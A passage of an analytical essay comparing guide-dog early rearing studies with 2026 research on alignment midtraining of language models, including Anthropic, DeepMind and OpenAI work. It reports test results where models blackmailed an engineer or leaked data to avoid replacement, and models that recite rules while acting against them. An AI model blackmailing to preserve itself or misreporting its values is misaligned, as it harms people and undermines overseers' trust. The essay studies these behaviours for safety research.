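| Vaterlaws-Whiteside and Hartmann | Sounds, sights, textures, handling and puzzles, five times a week from 1 to 6 weeks of age | 34 retriever puppies, half of each of 6 litters treated | 8 months | Better ratings on four traits |
| Stolzlechner and colleagues | Startling noises, unfamiliar objects and puzzles, 12 sessions from about 3 to 6 weeks | 83 puppies of eight breeds, half of each of 12 litters treated | 6 months, for 67 dogs | About 0.7 standard deviations at 6–7 weeks, no difference at 6 months |
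| Baqueiro-Espinosa and colleagues | Friendly human contact for the mother in the last four weeks of pregnancy | 59 puppies, from 5 treated and 5 untreated mothers | About 8 weeks | Different effects in males and females |

The guide dog trial is the best evidence that the effects of early experience can last after puppies leave the nest. The treated puppies had the same parents as the untreated ones and were reared by the same mothers, yet more than six months after the programme ended, their raisers rated them better for separation-related behaviour, distraction, general anxiety and body sensitivity. The p-values for the last two were 0.02 and 0.03. With 17 dogs in each group, these correspond to differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

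Such large effects from a small sample are likely to shrink in a replication. The results for anxiety and body sensitivity would not remain statistically significant after a correction for testing even these four traits. The study also measured behavior by questionnaire, and ratings at eight months only imperfectly predict which dogs will graduate.

Stolzlechner and colleagues ran a larger and more tightly controlled trial. Half of each litter did exercises, such as climbing over a low barrier or recovering from the clang of a dropped pan lid, and the experimenter spent the same amount of time petting and playing with the other half. She divided the puppies semi-randomly so that both halves had similar numbers of males and females. A colleague who did not know which puppies had done the exercises scored the videos.

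At six to seven weeks, the trained puppies startled less when a balloon burst, approached a jerking toy sooner and solved a puzzle faster. The petted puppies greeted a friendly stranger sooner and stayed with her longer. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (Riemer, Bonorand and Stolzlechner, 2024) analysed the same puppies and found no significant difference in how often the two groups looked back and forth between a person and an object.

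By six months, the owners' ratings of the trained and petted dogs did not differ on any of six measures, but litters still differed clearly in fearfulness (p = 0.007) and aggression towards people (p = 0.002). Stolzlechner and colleagues conclude that genes, the litter's environment, or both mattered more than the exercises. That conclusion is fair for twelve short sessions, but it doesn't favour genes over mothering, because the litters differed in breed, breeder and mother all at once.

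It also does not prove that the benefit disappeared. If the benefit had faded by half, to 0.35 standard deviations, the researchers would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it with 67 dogs. Owners' answers to general questions are probably also less sensitive than a test with a bursting balloon.

The two split-litter trials may disagree about lasting effects because their untreated puppies were reared so differently. The guide dog puppies received fairly little stimulation under the standard routine, and the programme gave the treated half about 25 sessions. The Austrian puppies lived mostly indoors with their breeders and had already encountered most of the things in the guide dog programme. Extra experience may make less lasting difference where ordinary rearing is already rich, which would also fit the Duke result. This explanation was proposed after the fact, but a school could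 test it by running the same programme in a plain kennel and in busy homes.

The experiment on pregnant mothers is harder to interpret. Among puppies whose mothers had received extra human contact, females were more confident with an unfamiliar object, while males were less confident and explored less. Because whole litters received the treatment, the 59 puppies provide only about as much information as 24 unrelated ones if littermates correlate at 0.3. Analysing each sex separately on three tests also makes a chance finding more likely. Weeks of friendly attention may also have changed how the mothers treated their newborns, so the effect may have come from care after birth rather than through the womb.

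Baqueiro-Espinosa and colleagues also filmed the mothers for three weeks after the birth. Puppies that received more care explored more and were friendlier to a person. This matches the beagle result and conflicts with the guide dog result. But the researchers only observed the care, so the puppies could also have inherited these traits.

Most of these experiments stop before the puppies leave for their new homes. In a series of experiments, Pluijmakers (2005) showed puppies video images at three to five weeks of age and tested them at seven or eight weeks. No experiment here followed dogs to graduation, and none can identify a sensitive period, because none gave the same treatment to older puppies. The split-litter trials show that puppies with the same parents can turn out differently, at least for a while, because of how people treat them. They can't show whether the mother's behavior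 matters, since both halves of each litter had the same mother.

### Swapping puppies between mothers

Chastant proposes exchanging half of each litter between mothers with contrasting styles. A school would pair a very attentive mother with a less attentive one that gives birth at about the same time. Staff would choose which puppies to exchange by lot, and each mother would raise some of her own and some of the other's. Raisers and instructors would not know which puppies had moved.

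The exchange should wait until the puppies are about a day old. Puppies get most of their early immune protection from their mother's first milk, and they can absorb it only during roughly the first 12 hours. The delay would have little effect on the experiment, because Foyer and colleagues found that attentive and less attentive mothers hardly differed on the first day.

If care causes the failures, puppies raised by attentive mothers should fail more often, whichever mother gave birth to them. If the cause is inherited, a puppy's chance of failing should depend on its birth mother. It would also depend on her if the important influence came from the womb, so that result would count against care without proving a genetic cause. If both mothers matter, the experiment would show how much each contributes.

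Some mothers with similar styles should exchange puppies too, to check whether the move itself has an effect. The researchers would also need to mark the puppies and time each one's care separately, as Guardini's group did, because a mother may treat foster puppies differently from her own. A puppy that cries a lot may also draw more attention from any mother, in which case its temperament would partly determine the care it gets.

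The number of dogs needed depends on the size of the effect. About 66 would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 15% against 45%. For a more plausible difference of 25% against 35%, the school would need about 650, and more if puppies in the same nest resemble each other for reasons other than care. The Seeing Eye would take over a year to breed that many, and Guide Dogs in the United Kingdom about half a year. Either school would then wait two years for the dogs to finish training. The Seeing Eye already moves puppies out of very large litters. If staff chose those puppies at random and filmed both mothers, the school could begin collecting this evidence without moving any more puppies than it does now.

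## The case that midtraining resembles early rearing

Nobody has swapped newborn puppies between mothers, but several groups ran the equivalent experiment on language models in 2026, mostly with alignment midtraining. Their results support the idea that a middle stage of training, like early rearing, can change what a model learns from later training.

### Earlier comparisons with raising a child

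In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace a line from Turing's proposal to *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting a model's training text as the experiences of a single "I", arranged from simple to complex and carrying the developers' values from the first token onwards. Because they suspect that the best chance to instil values may have passed by the time post-training begins, they argue for rearing from the start of training and do not make a case for a middle stage.

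Other writers' analogies are more compatible with a middle stage. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) likens a model's architecture and pretraining to the structure that nature gives a child, which makes pretraining more like breeding than childhood. The closest comparison to midtraining is in a forum essay, *Models can't remember their training neither can you*, which discloses help from two AI models. It likens forming a model's character just after pretraining and before fine-tuning to a child's early attachment to its caregiver, and cites a midtraining experiment in support of this timing. The essay also proposes that training data should show the model making mistakes and repairing them, and its author has designed an experiment to test this.

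All of these writers have human children in mind. A guide dog is a closer match in one respect, because its upbringing and its job training are separate stages with different teachers. Alignment midtraining is likewise separate from the later training on conversations, in which a model learns to be an assistant.

During job training, an instructor can't walk a guide dog down every street it will work on, and a developer can't show a model the right answer to every request. The dog and the model both have to generalize from what they learned to new situations, and there is usually more than one way to generalize from the same lessons.

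### How model spec midtraining works

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme designed a middle stage of training to influence which extension a model learns. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Developers usually teach the spec by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which the assistant follows it. The added stage comes before this fine-tuning.

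The researchers first write a spec that gives reasons as well as rules. In the spec for one experiment, they explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

They then generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind adapts the method to its Gemini 3 Flash model. The documents included Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already has the intended traits. Before writing each document, the team found it helpful to decide which trait it would illustrate, how the trait would show, and why Gemini's action was an example of it.

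Next, the model trains on these documents by predicting their text, as it did with other text in pretraining. Nobody asks it questions or scores its answers at this stage. The developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are short conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec intends.

### The same lessons about cheese, but different values

Li and colleagues tested the idea on two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained them as a preference for things that are affordable and easy to get, and the other as a preference for things associated with America. They continued pretraining each copy on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both identically on chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie, a choice that fits either explanation.

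The researchers then asked both copies about topics other than cheese. The copy trained on documents about affordability favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Since both copies had the same fine-tuning, the difference must have come from the documents.

To check whether the documents alone had taught these values, the researchers trained other models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese lessons. These models expressed the wider values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese lessons. The cheese lessons therefore contributed, and their effect depended on what the model had read first.

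Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got a similar result with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who followed a charter based on fairness, and another described clerks who maximized profit. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 assignments for which both motives gave the same answer. When the researchers made the motives conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. (A few contrary examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to reverse these preferences.)

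Midtraining can also affect what a model keeps from later training that teaches several things at once. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, in which AIs may misbehave for research purposes although they behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on reckless financial, medical and sporting advice, with a prompt stating that it was in quarantine. Some versions of the advice were in German or Shakespearean English.

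Outside quarantine, the midtrained model gave reckless advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but no midtraining. It still carried over the German and the Shakespearean style, so the documents had not simply made it learn less. Similarly, when a lorry backfires during a lesson, a guide dog school hopes the dog will remember the route without concluding that streets are dangerous. But O'Brien and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the effect in a smaller and a larger model, and a simpler technique, explicitly asking for bad advice during fine-tuning, worked better overall.

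### Misbehaviour in the Qwen models

The cheese experiment is a toy example, so Li and colleagues also studied agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In their test, a model handles a company's email and finds evidence that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking company information or endangering an employee.

The fine-tuning demonstrations, by contrast, were single exchanges with a user, with no email, tools or hidden threat. The models were two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Baines and colleagues later re-measured the models Li's group had released.

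| Training | Qwen2.5, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, re-measured | Qwen3, Li and colleagues | Qwen3, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The demonstrations in this table included written reasoning. Li and colleagues emphasize the fall from the top row to the bottom, but the effect of midtraining is the difference between the lower two rows. That difference is very large for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the demonstrations alone produced most of the reduction in misbehaviour, and midtraining reduced it by a further seven percentage points in the original results and three in the re-measurement. So the effect replicates, but its size depends heavily on how much the demonstrations reduce misbehaviour without midtraining.

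Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of misbehaviour if it had been trained on the documents first. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios come from one training run per condition, and they don't include the training on the documents.

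With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 without midtraining caught up with the midtrained version, and both almost stopped misbehaving. Midtraining may therefore give a model a head start that long training can replace. The test cannot settle this, because any remaining difference would not show when both rates are near zero. A guide dog school would still value such a head start, since it has only a few months to train each dog.

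Li and colleagues also compared three specs based on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons behind them, and a third split them into many detailed rules. Both longer specs produced better behaviour than the bare rules and made models less likely to misuse a safety policy to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, explanations reduced this kind of reasoning from 20% to 2%, while the extra rules reduced it to 12%.

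### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic uses a similar stage in training its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the company investigate why earlier versions sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. In one test, an AI learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats. The researchers think that when Claude acted as an agent instead, it relied on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs, partly through science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

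They tried to change those expectations by continuing a base model's pretraining on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model then learned to chat from a small, general set of conversations. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

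The stories are the part of this work most like rearing. None was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Their narration showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Similarly, a puppy raiser takes a puppy to the shops in the hope that it will later stay calm on a subway platform. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the emphasis on psychological health matters, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

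Models also learned the facts about the constitution less well when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and that chat mostly teaches them how to use facts they have already learned. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorize the text.

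But Google DeepMind's first midtrained models could list the intended traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The team worked for many weeks without good results, and midtraining often damaged the models' other abilities. Midtraining eventually improved behaviour on most of the team's safety tests, often adding to the effect of fine-tuning.

Kutasov and colleagues also show that later training can achieve a lot by itself. When they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. The documents are useful, but a model can do well on these tests without them.

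*Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle. Fine-tuning demonstrates part of the intended character, and the earlier midtraining documents are meant to extend that character to behaviour that fine-tuning doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues describe the results as positive in several settings, but weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or faced a conflict after fine-tuning.

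### Compassion towards animals

Most of this research concerns values that developers already try to teach in other ways. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals* because it gets little attention in ordinary training, which makes the effect of extra documents easier to isolate.

The researchers generated a few thousand documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making and associated it with good results, but contained no instructions to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers wrote questions and answers in which an assistant responded compassionately. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested both copies on 26 dilemmas about animals. Another language model scored the answers. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%,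 and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

This large gap does not show that documents are the better format, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the second (5.12 million against 0.19 million). A control model gives a better idea of the content's effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained it in the same way on documents about urban density, and it scored 44.8%, against 55.7% for the model trained on documents about animal welfare. The animal documents also made models more compassionate towards people, even though the documents never mentioned them.

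### The test of effect

The cheese experiment clearly passes the test of effect. The two copies started out identical, were trained on the same kind of documents and had the same fine-tuning, so each serves as a control for the other. Baines and colleagues also trained control models on an equal amount of ordinary text, which rules out extra training alone as the cause of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues' baseline skipped the document stage, so it controls for less.

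The evidence that alignment midtraining can have an effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a mother dog's behaviour does. The closest experiment in guide dogs gave extra socialization to half the puppies in each of six litters, and even littermates differ genetically.

The dog studies described here also don't show the most important part of the comparison, that dogs reared differently draw different conclusions from the same lessons. Attentive mothering predicts which guide dogs fail, and fearful puppies do badly, but both could be true if rearing only made some dogs more anxious. For now, the mechanism behind the analogy is better established in language models than in dogs. A school could look for it by raising puppies in two different ways, giving them identical harness training, and then testing them on a kind of obstacle their instructors had never used.

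### What survives later training

The most extensive test of persistence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. All the models then went through the same post-training.

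| Study | Training after the documents | Difference that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 2.15 million conversations, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Chat fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour | Better-behaved models kept their lead |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, documents against questions and answers | 5,000 unrelated examples | None on animal compassion (52.2% against 51.7%) |
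| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, animal welfare against urban density | Unrelated fine-tuning | More compassion towards people |

Tice and colleagues added documents throughout pretraining as well as midtraining, so their main result doesn't isolate the effect of a middle stage. However, they found that adding them only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about badly behaved AIs. Before post-training, it was slightly worse than the ordinary model on scenarios that matched its documents, but afterwards it was better. They suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target. This fits the idea that early experience changes the effect of later training, but the change may not go in the expected direction.

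The animal-compassion result faded quickly. After further training on only 2,500 unrelated examples, the document-trained model's score fell from 76.8% to 47.9%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect was fragile because they added the documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues started earlier. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base model in a separate experiment, ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion, though reinforcement learning from another model's feedback did not. The amount of material may matter more. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

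Kutasov and colleagues' result is the most relevant to how companies train their models, because it includes reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then trained all four further. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout this further training, both in avoiding harm and in actively behaving admirably.

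However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. Harness training is different, because an instructor mainly teaches a dog to guide and relies on its temperament holding up meanwhile. Training a model to solve maths and coding problems would be a closer equivalent. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, most of the effect of midtraining faded after this kind of training.

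## The case that midtraining does not work like early rearing

Midtraining would be a poor equivalent of early rearing if a little contrary training could undo it. In the most thorough test of this, Baines and colleagues confirmed that midtraining documents can steer a model, but found that 164 contrary examples among the 8,192 in a later training stage cancelled most of the effect.

### The ship-dispatch task

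In the experiment's fictional world, an AI clerk assigns one crew to each trading voyage, based on a list of the crews' skills, specialties, recent work and prices. Under the profit motive, called Coin, it picks the crew with the lowest total price. Under the Charter, it ignores price and rules out any crew that lacks the necessary skill or specialty, or that has already completed three voyages that week. Among the rest, it picks the crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties.

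Training had three stages. In midtraining, a base model learned to predict an even mix of ordinary text and documents about clerks with one of the two motives. A control model trained on the same total number of tokens, all ordinary text. Next, every model trained on about 100 million tokens of general conversations to learn to follow instructions. Finally, the models learned the dispatch task from 8,192 examples that gave the right crew without explaining the choice. In the basic version, these examples were ambiguous because the Charter and profit always pointed to the same crew. In two other versions, the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones in which the motives conflicted and the answer favoured one of them.

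The table shows how GLM-4.5-Air then handled new assignments in which the motives conflicted. For the models that received it, document training used 190 million tokens.

| Midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favoured profit | 2% favoured the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% Charter, 7% profit | 13% Charter, 82% profit | 92% Charter, 5% profit |
| Ordinary text (control) | 37% Charter, 55% profit | 5% Charter, 92% profit | 77% Charter, 9% profit |
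| Profit documents | 5% Charter, 92% profit | 0% Charter, 62% profit | 38% Charter, 46% profit |

(The remaining answers named some other crew or were unreadable.)

The drop from 90% to 13% is the main result, but comparison with the control better measures what midtraining still contributed. With ambiguous examples, the Charter documents raised the rate of Charter choices 53 percentage points above the control's. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the documents raised it only 8 points above the control's. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only from 13% to 17%.

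The opposite case is less clear. Baines and colleagues report that 2% of Charter examples made the profit-trained model sometimes follow the Charter, but it still chose the profitable crew more often. It remained 37 points more likely than the control to choose profit, the same gap as with ambiguous examples. This result was unusual, however. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the gap shrank from 37 points to 6.

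So few examples can have such a large effect partly because they are the only ones that distinguish the motives. A model that always picks the cheapest crew gets all 8,192 examples right, while one that follows the Charter gets 164 wrong, so profit explains the examples better. But this cannot be the whole reason, because most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared in another test, where 10% of the examples favoured profit and 10% favoured the Charter, so neither motive fitted them all.

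### How much contrary training there was

The paper contrasts the 190 million tokens of documents with a tiny number of conflicting tokens, but it gives that number as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 in different places. According to its description of the data, each of the 164 examples has 300 to 1,200 tokens, which makes a total of about 49,000 to 197,000, so 45,000 is slightly too low. A total of 80,000 is plausible, at about 490 tokens per example, and 180,000 might count both of the models' passes through the data.

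Even these figures overstate the contrary training in one sense, because the models learned only from the answers, which make up about 2% of each example, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens per pass. The 190 million figure counts 47.5 million tokens of documents four times, because the models trained on them four times. The imbalance is enormous on any count, but tokens are a poor unit for comparing the two stages, because an example of the task teaches a model more about that task than a page from a fictional harbour memo does.

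### Knowing the Charter without following it

In conversation, the model trained on 2% of profit examples was almost indistinguishable from the one trained on none. Both did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter, gave its rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and said they preferred following rules to making money. A developer who only interviewed the two models would have expected both to follow the Charter. But when they actually chose crews, the model trained on profit examples chose the Charter's crew less often as its extra cost rose, while the other model's choices hardly changed.

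This may be partly because the researchers used LoRA for the last stage, a common technique in which they left the midtrained weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. The parameters that stored the Charter were therefore still intact in the model that did not follow it.

Traces of midtraining can also survive much heavier post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 2, an open model, trained with and without particular documents. About nine tenths of the raw statistical evidence of exposure remained after full post-training, including reinforcement learning. This is evidence that memory of the documents lasts, but not that values learned in midtraining do.

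Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude models trained on documents about the company's constitution. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Dogs have no counterpart to this split between describing a behaviour and showing it, because a dog cannot describe what its upbringing was meant to teach. A guide dog school has to judge a dog by what it does, which is also the safer way to judge a model.

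### Rules that the later lessons left out

Midtraining would be most useful if it taught behaviour that fine-tuning never shows. Baines and colleagues tested whether it does by fine-tuning models on examples that all followed the Charter, but where only five of its seven rules ever decided the answer. The other two, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks, mattered only in the midtraining documents. Every model, including the controls, learned the five demonstrated rules. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

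Part of this gain came from worked examples inside the documents. The researchers replaced the documents that worked through these two rules with general descriptions of the same total length. They report that the gain was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. If these numbers are multipliers, about 25 of GLM's 34 points and 4 of Gemma's 11 remained. If they are the fractions lost, about 9 points remained for GLM and 7 for Gemma.

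A separate test with Gemma 3 12B is easier to interpret. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the usual Charter documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, but documents without worked examples raised them only to 37%. This fits poorly with the idea that midtraining instils principles that a model uses to work out the right behaviour. The models seem more like puppies, which learn from experience and not from descriptions of it.

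The researchers got a worse result with an invented programming language, Python 4. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its unusual rules, while four others appeared only in the midtraining documents. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the document-only rules in 75% of the problems that called for them. After 1,024 fine-tuning examples that did not involve those rules, it used them in 50%. Gemma 4 12B's rate fell from 48% to 9%. Later training can therefore weaken what a model learned in midtraining without contradicting it. Some of the effect survived, since models that had not trained on the documents almost never used these rules.

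### Reinforcement learning

Midtraining also had less influence when the last stage was reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples. The researchers tested this on Gemma 4 26B, again with ambiguous assignments. According to their text, the Charter documents added 34 percentage points to the rate of Charter choices after ordinary fine-tuning and 8 after reinforcement learning. (Their full results list 40% against 20% for ordinary fine-tuning, so the first gain may be closer to 20 points.)

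When the model reasoned before answering, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow the choice of crews, sometimes quoting it, but then picked the profitable crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. O'Brien and colleagues report that their documents about a "quarantine" mode could also limit the misbehaviour a model learned through reinforcement learning.

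### The test of persistence

The effects of midtraining seem to last best when later training rewards something similar, as it did for the Claude models that kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour.

Practical skills follow the same pattern. In *MidTool* (2026), midtraining taught models to use software tools. Models without it largely caught up on the tasks used for reinforcement learning but stayed behind on other tests of tool use. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that a midtrained model kept a lead of about two points on a test of fixing real software bugs. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only 20 steps of reinforcement learning in a single run.

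Results are mixed when the training that follows midtraining is unrelated to it. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, and another copy on the same amount about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three to solve problems in subjects such as maths and coding, with no safety training.

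On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. In conversation, the two document-trained copies did at least as well as the third, but which documents they had read mostly made little difference. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The values had therefore faded, but they had also never extended far beyond the documents. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it tried only one kind of document.

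The animal compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught a small model also faded under unrelated training. They note that this conflicts with earlier work suggesting that later training weakens a behaviour only if the training directly opposes it. Tice and colleagues' models, which were trained on far more documents, kept much of their advantage.

Alignment midtraining therefore passes the persistence test when later training supports it, only sometimes passes when later training is unrelated, and often fails when later training contradicts it. Harness training is most like the unrelated case.

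The evidence on persistence in dogs is mixed too, since the two split-litter trials of early socialization had conflicting results on whether the benefit lasted. The clearest contrast with midtraining comes from the puppies raised in fields without people, which by 14 weeks could no longer form normal relationships with people. None of the midtraining experiments showed similar resistance to later experience.

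### What the stress test leaves standing

Much in the experiments also supports midtraining. When the examples were ambiguous, the documents steered all three of the larger models in the main experiments, although they had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when later training fully specifies the intended behaviour, but they object to relying on it to make up for gaps or mistakes.

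Their attempt to repeat an earlier experiment suggests that the ship-dispatch result may be unusually severe. They took the Qwen2.5 model from Li and colleagues' study of blackmail-like behaviour and replaced some of the good demonstrations with bad ones.

| Bad demonstrations | Misbehaviour with midtraining | Misbehaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The bad examples did harm in both cases, but midtraining made a difference of 38 percentage points before them and 34 afterwards. With 20% bad demonstrations, however, the midtrained model's misbehaviour rate reached 67%, about the same as before either stage of training. One possible reason for the difference is that the Charter is an arbitrary set of rules, whereas ordinary objections to blackmail appear throughout a model's training.

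Their repeat of the cheese experiment is less favourable. To test whether the documents really change what a model learns from the cheese lesson, or just add an effect of their own, the researchers calculated

(documents and lesson) − (lesson only) − (documents only) + (neither),

where each term is how strongly a model expressed the wider value. A positive result means that the documents and the lesson did more together than their separate effects would add up to. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the family used in the original experiment, the result was positive for pro-American values but not for affordability. The effect is therefore real in some models, but less dependable than the original experiment suggested.

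Companies may also get better results than outside researchers. Baines and colleagues worked from published descriptions and expect that leading developers have more effective methods. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But Anthropic also changed its demonstrations and reinforcement learning over the same period, so we cannot tell from those models how much the documents contributed. Like the critics, Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training encouraged cheating.

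### Structural differences

Midtraining is a separate stage only because developers make it one. Before, during and after midtraining, a model learns by predicting text, and training makes the same kind of small adjustments to its weights or to a small set of weights added to them. In the ship-dispatch experiments, midtraining and instruction training had the same peak learning rate. A puppy's stages, by contrast, come partly from its own growth, such as the opening of its eyes and ears.

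This refutes the strongest form of the analogy, which holds that midtraining is formative because of when it happens. A socialization period in dogs is no reason to expect one in a model, so only experiments that move the midtraining documents to a different point in training can show that timing matters. The looser claim, that earlier training can change what later training teaches, is unaffected because it does not depend on biological stages.

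Developers can also add the effects of a model's "upbringing" after the rest of its training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies a technique called grafting, in which researchers train a base model on documents, calculate how its weights changed and add that change to a model that has already finished post-training. Baines and colleagues used grafting in their reinforcement learning experiments. Nobody can add the effects of a puppy's first three weeks to an adult dog. This difference limits the analogy but doesn't defeat it, because documents may influence a model even if developers can add that influence later.

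A mother dog's temperament is partly inherited, and she passes some of the genes behind it to her puppies. She also adjusts her care to how they behave. A midtraining document stays the same whatever the model predicts, and it contributes nothing to the model's weights at the start of the stage. The central dispute about maternal care, whether the mother's behaviour or her genes made the difference, therefore does not arise for midtraining.

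The closest equivalent to a mother is the language model that writes the documents, and the choice of model affects the result. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models identical templates, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a compassion score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. If a company uses one of its own models to write the documents, that model and the one being trained may also share pretraining data, a little as a mother and puppy share genes. But the company can easily switch to a different model to write them.

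These differences rule out the comparison with a mother. They are a weaker objection to the comparison with a puppy raiser, who is not related to the dog. But raisers adapt to the individual puppy, for example by taking a difficult one out less often. The closest equivalent in a model's training is reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers determine what it learns from next.

Finally, developers can copy a model, change one stage and run the rest again, which no dog school can do. This difference limits how far evidence from one field can support claims in the other, but it is irrelevant to whether the two processes work alike. The advantage is also smaller in practice, because large training runs are expensive. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once per condition. Four of their Gemma 3 27B controls, which differed only in the amount of ordinary text they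 were trained on, chose the Charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time after the same ambiguous fine-tuning. Gemma's 11-point gain on the undemonstrated rules could therefore be due to chance, as could a difference between two litters.

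## Whether the order of training matters as age matters for a puppy

The remaining question about midtraining is timing, or whether the same documents would have less effect at another point in training.

A model would have something like a puppy's socialization period only if early data had effects that later training could not fully undo. Order could also matter in two other ways that are easy to confuse with this one. The latest data might count most because nothing has overwritten it yet, or a middle stage might help by easing the change from general text to a specialized task.

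### Image networks that saw badly at first

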